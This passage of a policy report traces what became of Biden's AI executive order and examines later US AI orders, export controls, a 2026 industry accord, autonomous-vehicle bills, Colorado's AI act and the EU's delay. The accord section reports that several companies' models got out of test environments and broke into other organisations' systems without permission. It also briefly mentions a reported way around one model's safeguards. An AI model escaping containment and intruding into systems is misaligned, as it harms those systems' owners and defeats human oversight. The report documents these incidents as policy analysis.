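| Not confirmed as finished | 10 | 20 |

Of the ten in the first column that Stanford couldn't confirm, eight were under way and two left no clear public trace. Stanford's announcement counted work in progress and put the success rate at 90%. The stricter 52% is the better measure of whether agencies finished on time, though the 90% indicates that they plainly weren't ignoring the order.

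Both unconfirmed tasks seem to reflect poor record-keeping. In one case, according to the White House's fact sheet, the Transportation Department had created a working group on AI and asked several councils for advice, but there was no other evidence of this. The Homeland Security Department was justified in not publishing agencies' assessments of how AI might endanger power grids and similar systems.

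The 71% figure under Biden is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of under 40%. The 2022 paper covered every requirement in three documents, up to nearly four years after the first of them, while the later counts cover only tasks that had fallen due and that the White House said were finished. Even so, agencies were clearly quicker under Biden. Stanford's researchers credited clearer tasks, named officials and firm deadlines, which fits the earlier finding that specific instructions improve compliance.

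Agencies moved quickly partly by overworking their staff. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told Axios that agency staff took on the order's tasks in addition to their existing ones: "We didn't take things off their plate." In Turner's model, agencies put less effort into an order that may not last. Agencies hurried to carry out Order 14110 even though an election was a year away, but one order can't refute the model.

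Stanford last updated its tracker on June 18, 2024, before the large batch of deadlines at 270 days. No independent count of the same kind covers the second half of the order's time in force. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) covers how agencies had appointed chief AI officers and planned to comply with OMB's memo. It was published on January 17, 2025, three days before the revocation.

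### The revocation of January 20, 2025

Trump cancelled Order 14110 in a list of 78 presidential actions. In the Federal Register text, Order 14110 appears between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening paragraph attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" and does not mention AI.

However, voters had more warning about this item than about most of the others, because the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order by name and said that it hindered innovation. The earlier objection that voters were hardly thinking of the revoked documents is weaker here.

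The list omitted Biden's order of January 14, 2025, signed six days before he left office, which directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres. Trump left that order in force for six months, then replaced it with his own on the same subject. The list also omitted Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, but Trump told his national security adviser to review all such memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

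### What became of each part

| Part | Begun | Fate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large models | January 2024 | Ended | January 20, 2025 |
| Rule to make those reports quarterly | Proposed September 2024 | Ended as a proposal | Unfinished on January 20, 2025 |
| Rule on foreign customers of cloud companies | Proposed January 2024 | Ended as a proposal | Unfinished on January 20, 2025 |
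| Homeland Security's AI advisory board | April 2024 | Ended | January 2025 |
| OMB's rules on using and buying AI | March and September 2024 | Replaced | April 3, 2025 |
| Chief AI officers | 2024 | Kept | Retained in the rules of April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Renamed | June 3, 2025 |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI and secure software | July 26, 2024 | Kept | Not withdrawn in the revocation |
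| Research computing pilot | January 2024 | Kept | Continued in 2025 |
| Staff hired for AI work | More than 150 by April 2024 | Partly kept | Dismissals from February 2025 |

**The reporting duty** disappeared completely, and it was the only item that had put a significant obligation on AI companies. Because the Defense Production Act did not change, a later president could order the Commerce Department to restart the survey, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act, but would have to rebuild it from nothing. Companies had no duty under the order to report training runs they started after January 2025, and no later survey can fully recover what officials would have learned at the time.

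The part of the cloud proposal on checking the identity of foreign customers rested on an order that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, and that Biden had also kept. The revocation therefore removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks, which the agency could still have put into a final rule.

OMB's rules had the strongest legal basis, because the AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue a memo and update it every two years for ten years. Trump's January 23 order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's two memos, and OMB replaced them after 70 days. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and inventories of AI uses, and still had to take precautions with high-impact uses, but the new memos put much more emphasis on adopting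 AI quickly.

This is the best evidence in the episode for the value of a statute. The new administration disliked the old memos and could rewrite them freely, but it could not lawfully go without one. However, the act only prescribes topics, such as civil liberties and barriers to innovation, and leaves OMB to decide what to say about them. A president can therefore satisfy it with a weak memo or, as the 917-day delay shows, a very late one.

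The AI Safety Institute was never in Order 14110, so revoking the order did not abolish it. Raimondo announced it on November 1, 2023, as a unit inside NIST that would test advanced models and help carry out the order. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Longterm Wiki. It survived as an official body that tests frontier models with the companies' cooperation, but dropping "safety" from the title was a deliberate signal about priorities.

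Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to set up its 22-member AI Safety and Security Board under a power in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Despite this statutory basis, the department's new leadership still ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in its first days, because the power to create a board includes the power to dismiss it.

**Published standards** fared well. NIST issued the final versions of its generative AI risk profile and its guide to secure software development for AI on July 26, 2024, meeting the 270-day deadline. Both build on older NIST frameworks, and the one for AI risks goes back to the 2020 statute. The guidance had always been voluntary, and companies that had built their testing around it had no reason to stop on January 20.

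The research computing pilot also grew out of both a statute and an order. In the 2020 act, Congress asked for a plan to give academics access to computing power and data. Biden turned the plan into a pilot in Order 14110, and the National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024 with ten federal agencies and 25 outside partners. The pilot continued after Trump revoked the order. Researchers at American universities liked it, the partners had already contributed, and it fit Trump's goal of American leadership in AI.

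**Hired staff** are the hardest item to trace. Agencies had brought in more than 150 AI specialists by April 2024 and expected to hire hundreds by that summer, but nobody has published a count of how many remained a year later. In February 2025 agencies dismissed thousands of employees who were still on probation, usually people in their first year or two, so anyone hired under Biden's programme in 2024 would have been at risk. Courts later reversed some of the dismissals. The US Digital Service, one of the main routes for hiring, became the US DOGE Service on the day of the revocation and lost dozens of staff within weeks.

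Staff turned out to be easier to remove than documents, although Lowande and Poznansky class assigning personnel as hard to reverse. That may be true of troops abroad, but a new administration can dismiss a probationary data scientist by email.

The items in the table that survived seem to have done so because a statute required something similar or because the new president had a use for them. Neither was true of the reporting duty. The items are too few, and the politics around them too complicated, to say which kind of protection mattered more. OMB's memos are the only case where a statute clearly protected the item, since Trump had ordered the revision of text he objected to and OMB still had to issue a memo.

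### Could Congress have codified the order in time?

People who think Biden's side wasted its chance to put Order 14110 into statute can point out that Congress had twice put parts of an AI order in the defence bill, which passes every year. Congress could have done so again in December 2024, 420 days after Biden signed the order. Committees in both chambers had already approved bills that year, with votes from both parties, to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute, and large AI companies publicly supported the idea. When Biden signed the order, his requests to Congress were mainly about data privacy.

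Congress may have had too little time to codify Order 14110. Codification took 690 days for Order 13859 and 750 for Order 13960, both uncontroversial, while Order 14110 was in force for only 448 days. Republicans controlled the House throughout that period, and their party's platform called for repeal. After the November 2024 election, they needed only to wait ten weeks for the new administration. Congress had also left out of the earlier statutes anything that might lead to regulating companies, and there is no evidence in that record that it would have accepted a reporting duty in 2024.

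The two views concern different parts of the order. Codifying the institute was realistic, and its supporters came close. With a statute, Lutnick could not have changed its name or purpose without asking Congress, though Congress could still have cut its budget. Codifying the reporting duty was not realistic in that House. Foster's argument about weak and strong groups fits this difference well. Companies supported the institute, while the reporting duty's natural defenders were researchers and safety campaigners. They had no industry support, and some of the industry lobbied against the duty.

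The reporting duty would have had a better chance of surviving as a final rule. If the Commerce Department had proposed the rule in the spring of 2024 instead of that September, a final version might have been in force by the autumn, and Trump could not simply have revoked it on his first day. But the department could not easily have moved much faster, because it was running the survey, setting up the institute and drafting the cloud rule at the same time. Opponents would also have sued, with a decent argument that a law on defence production does not authorise permanent reporting by software companies.

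## National AI orders and agreements since January 2025

In his second term, President Trump has governed AI mainly through executive orders and voluntary agreements. The White House's web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists eleven orders signed between January 2025 and June 2026, and he signed another in September 2026. He could issue the orders quickly, but none of them puts a general legal duty on AI developers. To restrict two frontier models in June 2026, the administration used an export-control statute that Congress passed in 2018.

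### Order 14179

Trump signed Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's Order 14110. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the order, he gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. He also told officials to undo any work under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim, which led to the new OMB memos described earlier.

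The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, one day late. A year later, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, most of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen some progress, but results in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports were still incomplete. That is about what one would expect from an order with no power over anyone outside the government. Officials wrote the plan almost on time because that was entirely up to them, but building a power line also requires a utility and a building permit.

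### The order against state AI laws

States had started to regulate AI, and some Republicans in Congress wanted to stop them. They tried to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to bills that had to pass, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump took up the same cause by executive order, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, describe. He gave his officials four main tools:

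- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example because they burden trade between states or conflict with existing federal law.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and deny the states that had them part of their federal broadband funding. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
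- **Existing regulators.** The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices might override a state AI law.
- **Legislation.** White House advisers had to draft a bill to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

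A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, so each tool depends on others. A judge has to accept the Justice Department's arguments. A state that lost its broadband funding could sue, as cities did over funding conditions tied to immigration enforcement. The two commissions can preempt state laws only as far as their own statutes allow, and Congress wrote neither statute with AI models in mind. The draft bill needs votes that the moratorium failed to get.

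The clearest result by December 2026 was in Colorado, where the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit within about six months of the order, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, now part of SpaceX, had sued to block the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, which aims to keep AI systems from treating people unfairly in important decisions. The federal government can now make its own arguments as a party, but only a court judgment can strike down the law. Colorado's legislature has also amended the law, which changes what remains in dispute.

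States have kept legislating. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models (Bailey 2026, *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*). Some legislators elsewhere may have dropped or softened bills for fear of a lawsuit or a loss of funding. A list of enacted laws would not show this, so the order may have had more effect than its record in court suggests. But after a year it had done very little to preempt state law.

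### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

The June 2026 order came about because AI models had become good at hacking. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Only a few companies had access to such models, on condition that they restricted their use. But other developers would probably catch up, and some might release similar models to anyone. *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed how Mythos had changed the administration's view of AI risk. By then there were already reports of a plan to vet models before release.

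The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on planes. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called Trump that morning. Sacks passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice and help China catch up. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

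He signed a revised version in private on June 2. The main change was to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former lawyer for Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had gained little beyond a delay, since the two documents were practically the same.

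Trump could drop the order after one morning of phone calls and revive it twelve days later. A bill in Congress is harder to stop that way because it has many sponsors, but once stopped, it is very unlikely to be revived within two weeks.

### The voluntary framework

Most of Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their computer systems and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

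The part about AI developers is short. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 60 days to design a process that works roughly like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
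3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before early access for partners, so the public release may be later still. The NSA measures a dangerous ability directly, which is better in principle than Biden's computing threshold, but a developer may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies. The tests also do not cover biological weapons or models that evade human control, both of which Biden's definition included.

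Trump also wrote into the order that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that the order does not specify what might happen to a company that does not take part. Agencies could still reward companies that do, and voluntary standards could later become conditions of government contracts.

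The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, and they appear to have met the deadline or come very close. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that White House officials reviewed a finished version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. This is thin evidence for an important claim, though it fits the timetable.

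It is much harder to tell how much companies have used the framework since August. The benchmark is classified, access comes with confidentiality terms, and the order does not require anyone to publish which models went through the process. Stanford's researchers tracked Biden's order through public records, a method that would find little here.

### An export licence for two models

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more restricted consumer version, Fable 5, in early June. On June 12, ten days after Trump ruled out licensing in Order 14409, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented.

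Americans could in principle have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiation, according to S&P Global, and then lifted it. In return, Anthropic agreed to conditions that included actively looking for security problems and fixing them, the German broadcaster DW reported.

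Lutnick's power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* explains. The letter did not strictly contradict Order 14409. Trump had only declined to create a licensing requirement under one section of the order and had left agencies' existing statutory authority in place, so the no-licensing clause was not a general promise to developers.

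This is the closest AI equivalent to California's suspensions of robotaxis. An agency used delegated authority to act within days of the models' release, and the company obeyed. But the DMV gives reasons for its suspensions, and its rules provide for a hearing within weeks. Bailey complained a month later that the government had still not officially explained why it imposed the restrictions or why it lifted them. Unnamed officials cited a method, reportedly found by Amazon, for getting around Fable's safeguards. Bailey notes that the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. When a member of Congress asked about Amazon's role, the head of export controls would not confirm or deny the press report.

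Export control is also an awkward tool for AI safety. It regulates foreigners' access to a technology, so it only indirectly covers a model that endangers Americans at home. The letter worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or could cut off. It would have had much less effect on a model whose parameters people around the world had already downloaded.

At about the same time, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models because the government asked it to. Bailey calls the episode "vibe policymaking". These events suggest that a company's decision to cooperate with the voluntary framework in August was not entirely free, since the government had just shown what other steps it could take. They do not show that the framework failed, because it was not yet ready.

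### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

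- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems without being told to;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes problems.

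Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 the same day. It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but existing statutes, rules and contracts keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, but only Congress can enact one.

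The accord came without dates. In early October, Trump created a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its members met the six companies on December 3 and announced a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

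| Date | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

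Companies can meet most of these dates with little effort. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and give it nothing to examine until spring, because the audit itself has no deadline. The companies also write their own minimum standards. They promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post.

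### What holds the companies to it

No law requires companies to meet the accord's dates, so a company that missed all of them would owe no fine. The accord contains no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Some weaker pressures remain. The FTC can sue a company that deceives consumers, so it would be risky for a company to advertise an independent auditor it had not hired. The FTC's chairman helps run the task force and would know what the company had promised. The board committee may matter more, because shareholders can sue directors who ignore a written warning about a dangerous fault. That gives directors a reason to act that doesn't depend on the White House.

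The June letter probably puts the strongest pressure on the companies. Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models with little public explanation, and the other five signatories saw it happen. Nvidia also needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell many of its best chips abroad. These companies have reason to stay on good terms with the administration, but the pressure disappears if officials lose interest in audits or want something else from them more.

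Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies taking responsibility. The accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense but does not commit anyone to support them.

### What a later president could do with it

The accord is not an executive order, so a later president would have nothing to revoke. The president who takes office in January 2029 could end the government's part in it by disbanding the task force or not calling the companies back. The companies could go on hiring auditors or stop. A president who liked the accord could ask for more, but could not enforce it without a statute.

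Biden's voluntary commitments show how such an agreement loses force. Fifteen companies had joined by September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". That announcement is now on an archived website that is no longer updated. Trump did not need to cancel the commitments, and companies that still test their models do so for their own reasons.

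Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but xAI, had also made commitments under Biden, which included testing by outside experts. The five include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models later broke into other systems. The earlier promises were not necessarily worthless, since companies found and disclosed many of the problems through testing. But a second set of promises from mostly the same companies deserves some scepticism until auditors report.

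The accord is most likely to last if its contents become ordinary practice or law. If each company has an audit team and a board committee by 2029, those people will defend their work, much as Foster's model predicts. A legislature could also copy the four layers into a statute, as Arizona did with its order on autonomous vehicles. Illinois has already made outside audits compulsory without waiting for the accord.

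### How quickly each one worked

At least 25 days passed between the first public reports of the June order and its signing, while Biden's main order took four months or more to draft. The time from signing to the first action outside the White House is a better measure of speed.

| Action | Signed | First concrete result | Days | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14179 | January 23, 2025 | Action plan, July 23, 2025 | 181 | No |
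| Order on state laws | December 11, 2025 | Justice Department joins the Colorado case, by June 2026 | About 180 at most | No |
| Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | Officials review the finished framework with four companies, August 3, 2026 | 62 | No |
| Export-control letter | June 12, 2026 | Anthropic withdraws two models | Almost none | Yes, on one company |
| Accord | September 29, 2026 | Auditors and safety teams due, December 31, 2026 | 93 | No |

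The accord's 93-day figure holds only if the companies meet the date. The accord had no timetable for 65 of those days, so its quick signing in September is weak evidence of how quickly safety work began.

### Is a voluntary agreement the price of speed?

Critics argue that the president can act quickly on AI but only weakly, because without an AI statute he can mostly just ask companies to cooperate. Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Frazier and Rozenshtein were more sympathetic to the draft, but they feared that voluntary review had become the most the administration would accept. In May, 17 days before the letter to Anthropic, they warned that if a serious cyberattack came, officials without a settled process would improvise under pressure and probably overreach.

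The table partly supports this. The one binding action was also the fastest, and it was binding because of a statute Congress passed in 2018. Biden's compulsory survey of AI developers was similarly quick because it rested on the Defense Production Act. So an action can be both fast and binding when an existing statute covers it. The lack of an AI statute explains only some of the weakness, however. Trump could have revived Biden's survey, and he chose to rule out licensing, so the voluntary approach was also a policy preference.

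However, there are practical reasons to keep early rules voluntary in a field that changes this fast. The NSA can change its benchmark as models improve, without a rulemaking. Nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model looks like, and a statute written now might make companies pay for the wrong kind for years. The government may also lack the staff for compulsory review. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months, which would have been a lot for the Commerce Department's testing centre to handle. Companies may also be more candid with officials who cannot punish them for what they reveal.

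Even some opponents of regulation distrust the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a fiction and warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, including its content. That worry looks reasonable after June. A company facing an unexplained licence requirement might prefer a statute with clear limits to a voluntary scheme backed by an implied threat.

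The field's fast pace is a better argument for flexible rules than for voluntary ones. California's DMV can limit a robotaxi company to certain roads and change the limits as the software improves, and the company must obey them. Voluntary tools seem most useful for working out which tests and audits are worth requiring. They are weakest against a developer that never signed, or one that thinks its model is safe and disagrees with the auditor. The accord has no provision for holding back a model that fails an audit.

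## The record of statutes: slow passage, amendment and expiry

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before any company had to comply with it. Congress has been trying to pass a general law on autonomous vehicles since 2017 and has not yet succeeded. Both cases give reason to doubt that statutes will fix the weaknesses of executive orders and voluntary accords.

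### Nine years of federal AV bills

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 by voice vote, a method it normally uses only when almost nobody objects. A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Several Democratic senators then held it up because they wanted stronger safety requirements and limits on contracts that push injured passengers into private arbitration. The death in Tempe came while the bill was waiting and probably hurt its chances. Supporters failed to attach it to larger bills at the end of 2018, and both bills lapsed in January 2019.

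Republican Bob Latta of Ohio and Democrat Debbie Dingell of Michigan introduced similar House bills in 2020 and 2021 that also failed to pass, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Under their 2026 draft, a manufacturer would write a *safety case*, a documented argument that its automated driving system is safe enough. The manufacturer would certify the safety case without outside approval and file it with NHTSA. After that, states and cities could no longer regulate the automated vehicle, although the draft may have left them some power over vehicles already in use.

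That exchange split the committee. Dingell withdrew as a sponsor before the vote on February 10, 2026, and the bill left its subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat opposed. *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (Legis1, 2026) reports that the panel approved eleven other vehicle bills by voice vote the same day, so the disagreement was specific to this bill. Democrats objected to the override of state law and to weak data reporting. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wanted figures on cars that stop unexpectedly, after a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars blocking traffic. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained that companies would not have to routinely submit their safety cases to regulators.

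The most serious objection to the SELF DRIVE Act concerns its effect on state law. California's permit system took Cruise's driverless cars off the road and Waymo's off the freeways. Under the Act, a document certified by the company itself might have displaced much of that system, while federal standards were not due until September 2027.

Legislation on driverless trucks advanced more easily. On May 22, 2026 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, the five-year transport bill, by 62 votes to 2. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill's trucking provisions, though its title is premature because only the committee had voted. The Transportation Department would have two years to write a performance standard. Manufacturers would certify, with a safety case,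 that their trucks were at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. A person would have to be on board any school bus or any truck carrying hazardous materials, and remote drivers would have to work in the United States.

The bill would also put most of NHTSA's crash-reporting order into statute for commercial vehicles, so a later NHTSA could not cancel that part. It would leave states most of their power. Existing law lets the department set aside a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) explains that the bill would only clarify that this power covers driverless trucks. The department would still need a separate proceeding to override a state rule, and it has rarely held one. The Office of Rep. Vince Fong's *Fong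 Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026) describes the provisions much more strongly, as a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers". Sidley's reading is more convincing because it analyzes the bill's text, while the press release seems to describe Fong's original proposal.

| Bill | Furthest point by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | Passed the House; died in the Senate |
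| Similar House bills, 2020 and 2021 | Introduced only |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Subcommittee, 12–11 |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, 2026 | Full committee, 48–1, without major AV provisions |
| BUILD America 250 Act, 2026, with driverless trucks | Full committee, 62–2 |

No general AV bill has become law, and the House vote of 2017 is still the only time either chamber has passed one. The trucking vote is weak evidence that a bill can win support from both parties if it leaves states alone and offers grants to retrain drivers. Members were voting on five years of money for roads, bridges and transit, and few would have rejected that over a subtitle on trucks.

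Congress also divides the subject awkwardly among committees. In the House, one covers how trucks operate and another covers how all vehicles are built. In the Senate, the leaders of the environment committee blamed slow drafting on the number of panels involved, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026).

Davis (2026) points out in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House never debated the BUILD Act and had fewer than 20 working days left after the November election. Davis writes for Transportation for America, a campaign group that wants Congress to abandon the bill. Up to a third of the committee's seats will change hands in January, when the bill lapses. If the new Congress passed the same trucking provisions in mid-2027, the federal standard would be due in mid-2029, almost twelve years after the first House vote.

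Local legislatures get stuck on similar questions. In Washington, D.C., a bill to allow autonomous vehicle deployment stalled in committee in November 2026 while council members and activists argued over lost jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

### Colorado's AI law, which never took effect

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or insurance. It required developers of "high-risk" systems and the businesses using them to assess the risks, take care to prevent discrimination and notify the attorney general in some cases.

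Colorado legislators passed the state's AI bill on the last day of their 2024 session. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked industry and other groups to help "fine tune" it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Within a month, the governor, the attorney general and the bill's Senate sponsor had publicly promised to revise it.

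| Date | Step | Duties due to begin |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Polis signs the act | February 1, 2026 |
| Spring 2025 | The regular session ends without agreement on changes | February 1, 2026 |
| August 28, 2025 | Polis signs a five-month delay | June 30, 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | xAI sues, and the attorney general agrees not to enforce the act for now | June 30, 2026, on paper |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs a replacement | January 1, 2027 |

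The delay came from a special session that Polis had called mainly to deal with the budget. Legislators introduced four rival bills on the AI act, ranging from a rewrite to full repeal, and Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* counts more than 150 lobbyists. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reports that Democrats, technology companies, consumer groups and unions negotiated for five days and could not agree on the substance. The House first voted for an October start, then accepted the Senate's date of June 30 by 48 votes to 14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025). Business Law Today argued that the delay was no victory for the technology industry because the act was still standing, but the act lasted less than nine more months.

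Colorado's replacement bill then went through in 13 days. Legislators introduced it on May 1, 2026, and it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Thirteen days is quick even for an executive order, but it understates how long adoption took, since a working group and two years of argument came first.

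Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. A business must now tell people when it uses automated technology to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the technology's part in it, and the person can ask for false data to be corrected and for a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

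Industry objected to the original act because of its cost. Many companies warned that it would drive technology businesses out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), and Polis agreed that it created a "complex compliance regime". The privacy group EPIC stressed in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new act repealed significant parts of the old one and delayed its start again.

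Consumer advocates have a good argument for the impact assessments that legislators dropped. A rejected job applicant can use the new rights to challenge one decision, but cannot see that the same software rejects most applicants over fifty. An impact assessment might find that pattern. The requirement never took effect, so nobody can know how many companies would have done serious assessments rather than filed boilerplate.

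Colorado's 2024 act lasted 727 days from signature to replacement, compared with 448 for Biden's AI order. But the Commerce Department was collecting reports under the order within about three months, while the Colorado act never imposed any requirements. Comparing survival times alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the act had more effect.

### The European Union's postponement

The European Union's AI Act has been law since August 1, 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The heaviest duties were to start on August 2, 2026, and cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties.

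The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, became law on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was 250 days after the proposal and six days before the old deadline. The deadline for high-risk systems sold on their own is now December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, it is August 2, 2028.

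The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which are supposed to tell companies how to comply, were not ready. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them (Data Protection Report, 2026). The reason is a fair one, because a company selling hiring software in early 2026 knew it would have to manage its product's risks but did not have the standards to test the product against.

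Digital-rights groups opposed the Commission's wider package as a rollback of protections. People screened by such software for jobs or credit will wait sixteen more months for the act's safeguards. The delay also favors companies that did nothing over those that spent money to prepare on time. Companies will probably now suspect that the 2027 date can move too. The Commission had first wanted the start to depend on when the standards were ready, with a final cut-off. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but will cause the same trouble if the standards are late again.

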